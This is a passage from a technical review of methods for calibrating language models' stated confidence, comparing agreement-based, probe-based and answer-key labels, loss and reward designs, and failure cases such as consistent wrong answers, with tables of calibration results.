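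Two details of the setup may have favored agreement. The empirical-accuracy label is the same for every reply to a question, whereas the agreement rate depends on the answer. If six of ten samples give the correct answer A and three give B, a reply of B is labeled 60% under empirical accuracy but 30% under agreement. The high sampling temperature may also have lowered the agreement rates, offsetting their usual tendency to exceed accuracy.

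The probe labels were better still. On the unfamiliar sets, their ECE was about half that of the agreement labels on Qwen and somewhat lower on Ministral. Averaging the probe's estimates over all 20 replies to a question improved the results again. This fits the finding that the probe mostly detects which questions a model can answer. Among replies to the same question, it separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.650 on Qwen and 0.637 on Ministral. Answer frequency did about as well, at 0.637 and 0.669.

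A developer with an answer key could also skip fine-tuning and rescale the original model's stated confidence. Xi and colleagues tried this with isotonic regression fitted on TriviaQA. The ECE on the unfamiliar sets was 0.274 for Qwen and 0.316 for Ministral. Training on agreement labels, which doesn't require an answer key, gave a modestly lower ECE for Qwen and a much lower one for Ministral.

### Why a less accurate label taught better

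The probe's labels were further from the truth than labels based on empirical accuracy. Xi and colleagues set aside half of the samples for each training question and compared the labels with the accuracy of that half. With ten samples on Qwen, empirical accuracy had a typical error of 0.077, against 0.187 for the average probe score.

To find out what made the difference, they built hybrid labels, which combine the order of one set of labels (which replies get more confidence than others) with the values of another. Suppose three replies have empirical-accuracy labels of 100%, 50% and 0%, and probe labels of 80%, 90% and 30%. Combining the empirical-accuracy order with the probe values gives 90%, 80% and 30%. Combining the probe order with the empirical-accuracy values gives 50%, 100% and 0%.

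Xi and colleagues trained Qwen on each combination. They also measured how closely each trained model's confidence followed its training labels on 1,000 of the training questions.

| Order | Values | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, unfamiliar | Correlation with own labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empirical accuracy | Empirical accuracy | 0.096 | 0.228 | 0.858 |
| Empirical accuracy | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 | 0.872 |
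| Probe | Empirical accuracy | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.903 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.920 |

On unfamiliar questions, the probe's ranking alone produced about 70% of the improvement. Its values alone halved the error on TriviaQA but produced no improvement on unfamiliar questions.

Nearly all the benefit of the probe's order came from questions that Qwen almost never got right, which made up 56% of the unfamiliar sets. On these questions, the model trained on empirical accuracy stated 29% confidence on average, compared with 18% for the model trained on the probe's order. The model trained on empirical accuracy showed the same weakness in training. On questions with an empirical accuracy below 5%, its stated confidence was off by an average of 27 points, even though it had been shown those near-zero labels.

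Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn only what its activations encode. The probe computes its estimate from those activations, so the fine-tuned model can learn to compute something similar. Empirical accuracy also varies for reasons the activations don't reflect. The model can memorize this variation for each training question, but that doesn't help it with new ones.

They say that the experiments fit this account but don't prove it. The hybrids cover only Qwen and only empirical accuracy, so they don't directly explain why probe labels beat agreement labels. The account also assumes that the base version, which does the learning, encodes the same information as the reasoning model that the probe reads.

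There is also a gap in the argument. Let $A$ be the model's accuracy on a question and split it into the part that the activations predict and a remainder $r$:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[A \mid h] + r, \qquad \mathbb{E}[r \mid h] = 0$$

An ideal probe outputs the first part. A model trained on $A$ with a squared-error loss and unlimited data would learn the same thing, because the remainder averages out. So the account needs another factor to explain the difference. It could be the limited data, which makes memorization possible, or the standard loss, which teaches the model to reproduce the labels' whole spread instead of their average.

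Further results suggest that the loss is part of the explanation. Xi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen on MMLU, this time without agreement labels. When they asked the same question several times, stated confidence had a standard deviation of about 20 points for the model trained on empirical accuracy and about nine for the model trained on probe labels. Empirical accuracy was again the more accurate label, with an error of 0.066 against 0.255, but training on it again produced worse calibration, with an ECE of 0.109 against 0.023. It also left the model worse calibrated than the original, which had an ECE of 0.085.

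If the loss is partly to blame, then a different loss might make better use of an answer key.

### ConfTuner: building calibration into the loss

To compute its Brier-style loss, *ConfTuner* has the model answer a question and looks up the probability $q_i$ that the model would state each confidence $i$ from 0 to $N$, where $N$ is usually 100. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

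$$\ell(q, y) = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it drew its confidence at random from those probabilities. When the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] = p(1-p) + \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(p - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

The model's stated confidence affects only the second term, which is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to $p$.

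In the earlier case, the model can't tell the questions apart. If it gets 59% of them right, stating 95% confidence six times out of ten and 5% the rest of the time gives an expected loss of 0.44, while always stating 59% gives 0.24. A single right or wrong answer is an even noisier signal than the accuracy of 20 samples, but this loss averages out the noise across questions.

The method needs little compute. Training on 2,000 HotpotQA questions with one answer each took four minutes on four A40 GPUs. *SaySelf* took two hours on the same hardware and used nine million sampled responses. The table gives averages over HotpotQA and four other question sets.

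| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECE, untrained | 0.277 | 0.378 | 0.439 |
| ECE, *SaySelf* | 0.249 | 0.341 | 0.406 |
| ECE, *ConfTuner* | 0.108 | 0.287 | 0.188 |
| AUROC, untrained | 0.592 | 0.616 | 0.522 |
| AUROC, *SaySelf* | 0.592 | 0.619 | 0.574 |
| AUROC, *ConfTuner* | 0.674 | 0.686 | 0.681 |

The comparison was unfair to labels based on sampling, so their defeat is less clear than it looks. The researchers reused *SaySelf*'s original training data, whose labels record how often Mistral 7B gave each answer. The three models in the table were therefore learning to report Mistral 7B's consistency rather than their own.

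In a better test, Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with the *ConfTuner* loss on its own answers to TriviaQA questions. On the unfamiliar question sets, the ECE was 0.125, about half the ECE with either agreement or empirical-accuracy labels and close to the 0.113 with probe labels. The AUROC was 0.815, higher than with any of the labels. This was a single run, starting from the instruction-tuned version instead of the base version. Still, it suggests that training on simple right-or-wrong marks can produce good calibration with a suitable loss.

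*ConfTuner* trains only the final number, so the reasoning before it can contain a different confidence. In one typical reply, the model reasoned that its confidence was "maybe around 60%" and then stated 20. A user who reads the reasoning would have trouble knowing which number to believe. About 22% of replies included a confidence in the reasoning, and in 28% of those it differed from the final number by more than 20 points. With probe labels, which also replaced the numbers in the reasoning, the gap was that large in only 0.1% of such replies.

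### Rewards for calibration

Like *ConfTuner*, reinforcement learning needs no confidence labels. RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues, uses the reward

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (c - p)^2$$

The best confidence to state is therefore $c = p$, and the reward still grows with $p$. This closes the loophole in *SaySelf*'s reward, because a wrong answer with zero confidence now earns 0 and a right answer with full confidence earns 1.

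In practice, models tend to get stuck near the confidence levels they start with, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* showed in 2026. In the paper's samples from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B, fewer than 5% of replies stated a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes, so a model that rarely states low confidence gets little chance to learn when to do so.

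The mathematics is simple. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of stating confidence $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating it, and $J$ the average reward over everything the model might state. If $\theta_i$ is the raw score that the model converts into $\pi_i$, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

The push towards a better confidence number is proportional to how often the model already states it. If the right confidence is "60%" but the model states it only once in 500 replies, the push is 0.002 times the difference in reward.

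When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't improve. The model's overall level of confidence became more accurate, but it didn't get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. It got 39.1% fewer problems right on one math test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and set each label halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's result, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. On a question with a 60% success rate, a right answer gets 80% and a wrong one gets 30%. The average label is still $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. They then draw equal numbers of replies for each label, because 61% of the labels would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1.

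The table shows the effect on RLCR and on Rewarding Doubt, a method by Bani-Harouni and colleagues that trains the confidence separately, after reinforcement learning has improved the answers. Each figure is an average over eight test sets. Training used only math problems.

| | ECE, math | AUROC, math | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
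| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| RLCR after CalibSFT | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.169 | 0.811 | 0.240 | 0.699 |
| Rewarding Doubt after CalibSFT | 0.143 | 0.870 | 0.189 | 0.739 |

Training on supervised labels alone calibrated the model on math about as well as RLCR did, with far less sampling. But it made the model's ranking of answers worse outside math, while reinforcement learning improved it. Combining the two methods gave the best results on every measure except Rewarding Doubt's ECE on math, where labels alone did equally well.

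Xi and colleagues had the same problem when they tried a reward like RLCR's on Qwen3-14B. In their longest run, of 437 steps, the average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. This is what the mathematics predicts for a model that starts out almost always confident. But they had done little tuning, so the result doesn't show that the reward can't work on that model.

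### Methods that need no training

A developer may not need to train the model if a better prompt works as well. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to answer 99 trivia questions and state their confidence in each answer. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples.

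These numbers are weaker evidence against agreement than they seem. Three samples allow only four possible scores, so many answers tie, and the models made just nine and eight errors. The stated confidence also varied with the prompt's wording. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers with equivalent prompts, the confidence crossed an 80% threshold for 4% to 9% of the answers.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found mixed results on harder questions. It tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science problems. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31 compared with 0.21 for stated confidence. But stated confidence, averaged over ten ratings, was better for deciding which answers to withhold. With so few questions, all these differences could be due to chance.

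A more promising approach is to make the model consider other answers before it states a confidence. In *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) had models give a probability for every possible answer, including "none of the above" if the question was open-ended. The table shows how this changed GPT-4.1's ECE on three multiple-choice tests. Two of the tests are medical, and MedXpertQA is much harder than the other medical one.

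| | MedQA | MMLU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, one confidence | 93.6% | 80.6% | 41.7% |
| ECE, one confidence | 0.053 | 0.172 | 0.564 |
| ECE, probability for every answer | 0.073 | 0.045 | 0.290 |

The method improved calibration most where the model was badly overconfident, but slightly worsened it on the easy test. It also made the replies longer. The benefit remained after reinforcement learning. With RLCR, Qwen3-4B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.174 on MMLU-Pro when it stated one confidence and 0.052 when it gave a full set of probabilities.

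Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, instead ask the model for its confidence in each alternative separately. Their method, DINCO, exploits models' tendency to accept whatever claim they see when they know little about a topic. A model might give 60% confidence to the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990, even though the two probabilities can't total more than 100%.

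DINCO has the model write several alternatives to its answer and rate each one in a separate prompt. If $f(a)$ is the confidence in the original answer and $f(b)$ the confidence in an alternative $b$, the adjusted confidence is

$$\hat{f}(a) = \frac{f(a)}{\max\bigl(1,\; f(a) + \sum_b w_b f(b)\bigr)}$$

The weight $w_b$ is low for alternatives that repeat each other or don't contradict the answer. In the birth-year example, the adjusted confidence in 1980 is $0.6 / 1.2 = 50\%$. A third year at 60% would reduce it to 33%.

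DINCO's final score averages this adjusted confidence with an agreement rate. With five alternatives and five samples, it had an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.879 for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA. Agreement among ten samples had an ECE of 0.236 and an AUROC of 0.785, and using 100 samples hardly helped. DINCO took 32% more computation than the ten samples.

The result shows that asking a model to judge competing answers reveals some uncertainty that more sampling doesn't. It isn't evidence against measuring agreement, which makes up half of DINCO's score. DINCO needs no answer key, so its score could replace the agreement rate as a training label. But the best version requires token probabilities. Without them, DINCO's AUROC for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA dropped from 0.786 to 0.605, well below the 0.750 for agreement alone.

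## What happens when a model is consistent but wrong, or right but inconsistent?

Repeated sampling can only reveal uncertainty that makes a model's answers vary. Every sample comes from the same learned weights, and only the random choices between tokens differ. If the model has learned a false claim so firmly that it gives that answer 95% of the time, drawing a thousand more samples would only measure that rate more precisely.

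### How a misconception gets a 95% label

Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In 20 samples, it answers "Sydney" 19 times and "Canberra" once. When asked for its confidence in "Sydney", it states 80%. The table shows the confidence each kind of label would train it to state, and the Brier score it would get on this question if it learned the label exactly. The third row assumes that 70% of all answers with 95% agreement are correct.

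| Label | Training examples | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement rate, modal answer only | "Sydney, 95%" | 0.90 |
| Agreement rate, every sample | "Sydney, 95%" 19 times, "Canberra, 5%" once | 0.90 |
| Corrected agreement rate | "Sydney, 70%" | 0.49 |
| Share of correct samples | "Sydney, 5%" | 0.003 |

Training on the modal answer raises the model's confidence in a false claim from 80% to 95% and can make it answer "Sydney" more often. Training on every sample also teaches the model to state low confidence in the right answer when it gives that answer.

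### How often consistent answers are wrong

The 2026 audit *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* measured how often models give consistent but wrong answers to hard questions. In it, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course sampled GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, three OpenAI models from 2025. They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, collecting 265,000 answers to 394 questions in total. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has four-option science problems, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

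Each participant compared two conditions on the same questions: nano with mini, mini with and without step-by-step reasoning, or mini with the full GPT-4.1. In the table, accuracy is how often the most common answer was correct, and the correlation is the rank correlation between agreement and whether that answer was correct. The mini and GPT-4.1 columns cover the same questions.

| | Nano | Mini | Mini, step by step | GPT-4.1 |
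| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA, mean agreement | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| GPQA, accuracy | 40% | 52% | 58% | 48% |
| GPQA, errors at 80% agreement or more | 50% | 36% | 28% | 48% |
| GPQA, ECE of agreement | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| GPQA, correlation | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| AIME, mean agreement | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| AIME, accuracy | 23% | 24% | 44% | 17% |
| AIME, correlation | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

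Agreement among a model's answers predicted correctness in every condition, but only weakly on GPQA. It was a better predictor on AIME, probably because wrong answers rarely match when there are a thousand possible answers.

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on GPQA but no more accurate than mini. It reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of questions, and its answer was wrong on 48% of those. Correcting the labels would make average confidence match average accuracy, but the labels would still do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. High-agreement answers would be labeled 52%, and the figures imply about 35% for the rest, so more than three-quarters of the questions would have nearly the same label.

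The errors also recurred across participants, who had written their own prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran the question, where "confidently wrong" means that agreement among its samples was at least 80% but no more than 30% of them were correct. Often only two or three people had run a question, and a few questions seem to have ambiguous or mistaken answer keys. Still, using different prompts evidently doesn't remove many of these errors.

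Some of the agreement came from the options' positions. In a follow-up on 48 GPQA questions, shuffling the options lowered mini's accuracy from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. Mini settled on the same option text in all three orders for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 for 56%. Both models avoided option D whatever it contained. A developer who always samples with the options in the same order may therefore be measuring the model's habit of picking certain letters.

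### Errors that survive shuffling

Shuffling the options removes that habit from the measurement, but not the misconceptions. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B 1,502 MMLU questions in four different orders, placing the correct option once in each position. They sorted the questions by whether the model's most common answer stayed the same. The table shows the average confidence from the original model, a probe on its activations, and three fine-tuned versions.

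| Source of confidence | Same correct answer in every order | Answer depends on the order | Same wrong answer in every order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, stated | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Trained on empirical accuracy | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Trained on probe scores | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Trained on averaged probe scores | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Actual accuracy | 98–99% | 42–46% | 4–7% |

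All five sources of confidence gave the stable wrong answers scores between 0.65 and 0.89. These scores were higher than those for the answers that changed with the order, even though the answers that changed were right about ten times as often. The confidence scores are therefore misleading for the model's most stable errors, because they rank these errors above its guesses.

The result for the model trained on empirical accuracy is the most discouraging. Its training labels came from an answer key, so the misconceptions in its training data had labels near zero, but this didn't teach it to recognize new ones. A firmly held false belief may look the same as knowledge inside the model. The probe results support this, since the probe's average score was 0.71 even on training questions that the model never got right.

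### Using the majority vote as an answer key

A developer without an answer key could treat the model's majority answer as correct. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects confidence estimates. Its method keeps a record of the model's past attempts at tasks, including the confidence it stated and whether it succeeded, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For a new task, a program finds the 50 most similar attempts with a similar stated confidence and computes their success rate. The model also reads some of the record and restates its confidence. The final estimate is the average of the success rate and the restated confidence.

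The method worked well with grades from an answer key. Zhang and colleagues then replaced those grades with the majority vote among the model's own samples. On questions where the majority was wrong, estimated confidence was 0.13 to 0.25 higher than with the answer key. The vote had marked the model's confident wrong answers as correct, and the method then retrieved them as evidence that similar answers could be trusted.

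The drop in AUROC depended on how often the vote was wrong. It was only 0.02 where the vote matched the answer key at least 86% of the time, but 0.14 to 0.24 where the vote was often wrong. Using grades from a separate language model that never saw the key barely lowered the AUROC. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the grades must be independent of the model's own judgment. That is plausible, but the separate grader was also right 91% of the time, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of independence from that of accuracy.

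### Does reinforcement learning make models agree with themselves too much?

Training on human feedback may explain why GPT-4.1 combines high agreement with ordinary accuracy. The audit suggests that this training concentrates a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but it didn't test this.

The mechanism is easy to see when the reward is agreement itself. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $r(a)$ is the reward for answer $a$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best new distribution is

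$$p'(a) \propto p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

For the question with probabilities 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, rewarding only the majority answer, with $r = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, raises the probability of A to 0.80 and lowers that of B to 0.15. If A is correct on half of many such questions and B on the other half, average agreement on A rises by 20 percentage points, while accuracy rises from 45% to 47.5%. If A were correct on less than about 43% of the questions and B on the rest, accuracy would fall.

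Rewarding agreement helps when the majority answer is right, as it often is. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) compared several ways of training Qwen3-4B on 83 competition problems without their answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the majority answer raised the accuracy of a single reply from 66.0% to 70.3%. Rewarding low semantic entropy, which directly encourages a narrower range of answers, raised it to 69.6%.

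Their own method did better, at 76.5%. They show a frozen copy of the model one of the model's own solutions that reached the majority answer. They then train the model, which does not see that solution, to match the copy's next-token probabilities. The gains were largest on problems where the majority answer was right but not dominant. Where the majority answer was wrong and the model was confident in it, training made the model worse, much as in the Sydney example.

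Narrowing can't fully explain the gains, because after training the model solved some problems it had failed in all 32 earlier attempts. Gkountouras and colleagues note, however, that other researchers attribute a substantial part of the gains from label-free reinforcement learning to sharpening, in which the model more often gives answers it could already find.

None of these experiments measured agreement and accuracy on the same questions before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, which would be a direct test. The closest evidence comes from Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, who found that instruction tuning worsened the calibration of answer probabilities far more than it improved accuracy. That fits the suspicion, but instruction tuning includes more than reinforcement learning.

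### Questions with several correct answers

Agreement can also understate accuracy when a question has several correct answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 20 sampled answers, six are acetaminophen, twelve are ibuprofen and two are wrong. The model is right 90% of the time, but the agreement rate is 30% for acetaminophen and 60% for ibuprofen. If a model is right with probability $P$ and its correct replies split evenly among $m$ answers, each of those answers has an agreement rate of $P/m$. With 90% accuracy and six correct answers, that is 15%.

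Wang and colleagues built a test of 12,000 questions in six subjects, including awards, rivers and mathematical concepts. A quarter of the questions had one correct answer, and the rest had two, four or six. To make the questions similar in difficulty, they kept the wording the same and changed only details, such as the range of years in "Name one person who received this award between…". The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

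| Number of correct answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Agreement rate | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| Probability of "true" when asked to check its answer | 79.2% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

Agreement was nearly calibrated on questions with one correct answer but 26 points too low on questions with six. Stated confidence was far too high throughout and barely changed. When Wang and colleagues mixed the question types, most methods also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because accuracy and agreement moved in opposite directions between the types.

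As the number of correct answers to a question rose from one to six, agreement fell by 15 points for the 70B model but by only 6 for the 8B model. Wang and colleagues think this is because larger models know more of the correct answers and so alternate among them. If so, labels based on agreement would penalize a model for knowing more.

One proposed method adds up the probabilities of the sampled responses instead of relying on the most common answer. It reportedly beat existing methods on mixed questions and still worked well on ordinary ones. In principle, though, the sum could also be high when a model's responses are split between two answers and only one is right.

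Another option is to count contradictions between answers, as Yona and colleagues do. When a question asks for any one drug, "ibuprofen" doesn't contradict "acetaminophen", so giving both doesn't lower confidence. But a model asked to name any one winner of a prize could invent a different name in every sample without contradicting itself, and its inventions would all get high confidence.

Agreement can understate accuracy even on ordinary trivia. Xi and colleagues compared agreement rates with probe scores on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. On 13.4% of them, the probe score was much higher than the agreement rate and closer to the model's actual accuracy. Qwen3-14B was right 77% of the time on these questions, but its agreement rate was about 39%.

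If 77% of the samples were correct and the correct samples for each question were all in one group, an average sample would agree with at least $0.77^2 \approx 59\%$ of the samples. Average agreement was only 39%, so the correct answers must have been spread over several groups. Either the questions had several acceptable answers or, perhaps more likely, the grouping method separated different wordings of the same answer.

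Xi and colleagues' detailed results show that the model trained on agreement labels did not inherit this error, although they write that it did. On the same questions, its stated confidence was 0.04 above its accuracy, not 0.38 below. The model apparently couldn't distinguish the questions with these misleadingly low labels from similar ones, so it learned something closer to the average for similar questions. This smoothing is an advantage of training over using the agreement rate directly, but it can't be relied on for misconceptions, which the model may be unable to distinguish from knowledge.

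### Using the pattern of a model's errors

If a model gets a question wrong in all ten samples, it may have given the same wrong answer ten times or ten different ones. The share of correct samples is zero either way. *From Sampling to Cognition* (Li, He and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that a label should reflect this difference. It distinguishes four patterns, based on whether the model is always or only sometimes wrong, and whether its errors are concentrated on one answer or scattered.

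Their target $T$ starts from the share of correct samples, $s$, and adjusts it using the entropy of the errors:

$$T = \begin{cases} \lambda\,(1-u)\left(1 - \dfrac{H}{\ln N}\right) & \text{if } s = 0 \\[2ex] s + \lambda\,(1-s)\,\dfrac{H'}{\ln N} & \text{if } s > 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $N$ is the number of samples and $u$ is the share of replies such as "I don't know". $H$ is the semantic entropy of the wrong answers, and $H'$ is the same entropy with the "I don't know" replies included as a group of errors. The constant $\lambda$ is 0.25 by default, and setting it to zero makes the target equal the share of correct samples. The table shows the target for some possible sets of ten samples.

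| Ten samples | Modal agreement | Share correct | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same wrong answer ten times | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ten different wrong answers | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| One correct, nine the same wrong answer | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Six correct, four the same wrong answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Six correct, four different wrong answers | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The last two rows make sense for a system that uses the most common answer, because a correct answer is more likely to remain the most common when the wrong answers differ from one another. The first two are harder to justify. Li and colleagues want the target to reflect what the model believes, so a model with a firm false belief gets a higher target than a confused one, but a user would want low confidence in both cases. The formula also behaves oddly when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. The target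 is then 0.25, but it falls to 0.10 if one of the ten samples is correct.

The method nevertheless improved results. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on trivia and commonsense questions, rewarding stated confidence close to the target and adding a bonus for correct answers. On test questions from the same sources, the ECE was lower than with training on the share of correct samples alone (0.075 versus 0.102 for Llama and 0.078 versus 0.148 for Mistral), and the AUROC was about 0.03 higher for both models.

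Another test compared the trained model's confidence on questions it always got right and questions it always got wrong. The averages were 9.1 and 5.4 out of 10, a gap of 3.7 points, compared with 1.2 when the model was trained on the share of correct samples. But the always-wrong set included only questions with widely scattered errors, where the target confidence is lowest, so the test doesn't measure confidence on repeated errors. The method does give repeated errors a much lower label than the agreement rate would, but that is because it uses an answer key.

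### What the remedies can catch

Some remedies change the labels, while others require extra work whenever someone uses the model.

| Remedy | Consistent but wrong | Several correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected agreement rate | Lowers confidence in all high-agreement answers, without singling out the wrong ones | Needs a separate correction for such questions |
| Share of correct samples | Gives low labels in training, but new misconceptions can still get high confidence | Works if the key lists every correct answer |
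| Shuffled options | Reveals errors caused by position | No help |
| Agreement with a second model | Reveals errors that the second model doesn't share | Can lower confidence further if the models prefer different correct answers |

Corrected targets can still be wrong because questions with the same agreement rate can differ in accuracy. Suppose half of the questions with 60% agreement have one correct answer and 60% accuracy, while the other half have several correct answers and 90% accuracy. The correction labels them all 75%, which is 15 points too high for the first half and 15 too low for the second, yet the labels would look perfectly calibrated overall.

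The audit compared the most common answers of three Claude models from Anthropic with GPT-4.1's on 46 GPQA questions. When a Claude model and GPT-4.1 were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong option. Checking answers against a second model requires no answer key, but it can miss errors that the models share, even when they come from different companies.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
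| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The chance figures allow for each model's preference for certain letters. The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus, which had few shared errors to compare. All four models got six of the 46 questions wrong, though some of those may have faulty answer keys.

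GPT-4.1 and each Claude model chose the same answer on 22 to 29 of the questions (48% to 63%). Six to ten of those shared answers were wrong, which is between a fifth and nearly half of them. A second model can therefore expose some repeated errors, but on questions this hard, its agreement is still far from a reliable sign that an answer is correct.

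## Does the trained skill carry over to new subjects, tasks and settings?

A developer makes confidence labels using a particular set of questions, one prompt and one version of the model. Users then ask about other things, and the developer keeps changing the model. Researchers call these differences between training and use distribution shift.

| What changes | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Subject | Training on trivia, use on medical questions |
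| Difficulty | Training on grade-school math, use on competition problems |
| Language | Training on Romance languages, use in Arabic |
| Way of asking | Training to rate one answer, use to compare two questions |
| The model itself | A lower temperature, a new system prompt or further training |

The confidence labels reflect how consistently the model answered the training questions. When users ask new questions, the labels still describe the model correctly because it hasn't changed, but they may not apply to those questions. Changing the model can make the labels wrong even for the training questions.

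### How a good correction goes wrong

Suppose answers with 80% agreement are right 75% of the time on the training questions. Corrected targets teach the model to state 75% confidence in them. The model will still state 75% on a new subject where such answers are right only 40% of the time, perhaps because misconceptions are common there, and so be overconfident by 35 points.

With a raw target, the stated confidence still measures consistency on the new subject, so a model that states 80% would repeat the answer about 80% of the time. But it no longer matches accuracy. Only 40% of such answers are right, which makes the raw number 40 points too high, compared with 35 for the corrected one. On an easy subject, where 95% of such answers are right, the raw number is 15 points too low and the corrected one is 20 points too low.

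Let $a_{\text{old}}(s)$ be the accuracy of answers with agreement rate $s$ on the training questions and $a_{\text{new}}(s)$ their accuracy on the new ones. If the model estimates its agreement rate perfectly, its miscalibration at that rate is

$$|a_{\text{new}}(s) - a_{\text{old}}(s)| \;\text{ with corrected targets}, \qquad |a_{\text{new}}(s) - s| \;\text{ with raw targets}$$

The correction helps only if accuracy on the old questions predicts accuracy on the new ones better than the agreement rate does. A correction based on a very hard set can make the stated confidence much less accurate. For example, a correction based on MMLU-Pro might turn 80% agreement into a 35% label, which would be 45 points too low on questions where such answers are right 80% of the time.

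The model may also misjudge how often it would repeat an answer to an unfamiliar question. If it can no longer tell which answers it would repeat less often, AUROC falls, and rescaling the confidence scores can't fix that. If only the conversion from consistency to accuracy is off, the model still ranks its answers well, so ECE rises but AUROC stays about the same. A small set of checked answers would then be enough to correct the scores.

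### Three familiar and three unfamiliar question sets

Steyvers and colleagues ran the most direct test of training on agreement. They sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1 from GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, using MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA. GPT-4.1 grouped the TriviaQA answers by meaning, while answers to the other two sets could be matched directly. Each training set had up to 2,000 questions, with corrected labels.

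The researchers then tested the models on three question sets not used in training. TruthfulQA has 790 questions, each offering a correct answer and a common misconception. MetaMedQA has 1,373 clinical questions whose options include "none of the above" and "don't know", either of which can be correct. They also used 649 legal reasoning questions from LegalBench. The table shows each score before and after training on all three training sets together.

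| | GPT-4.1-mini, AUROC | GPT-4.1-mini, ECE | Llama, AUROC | Llama, ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.51 → 0.71 | 0.54 → 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.62 → 0.84 | 0.66 → 0.05 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.27 → 0.08 |
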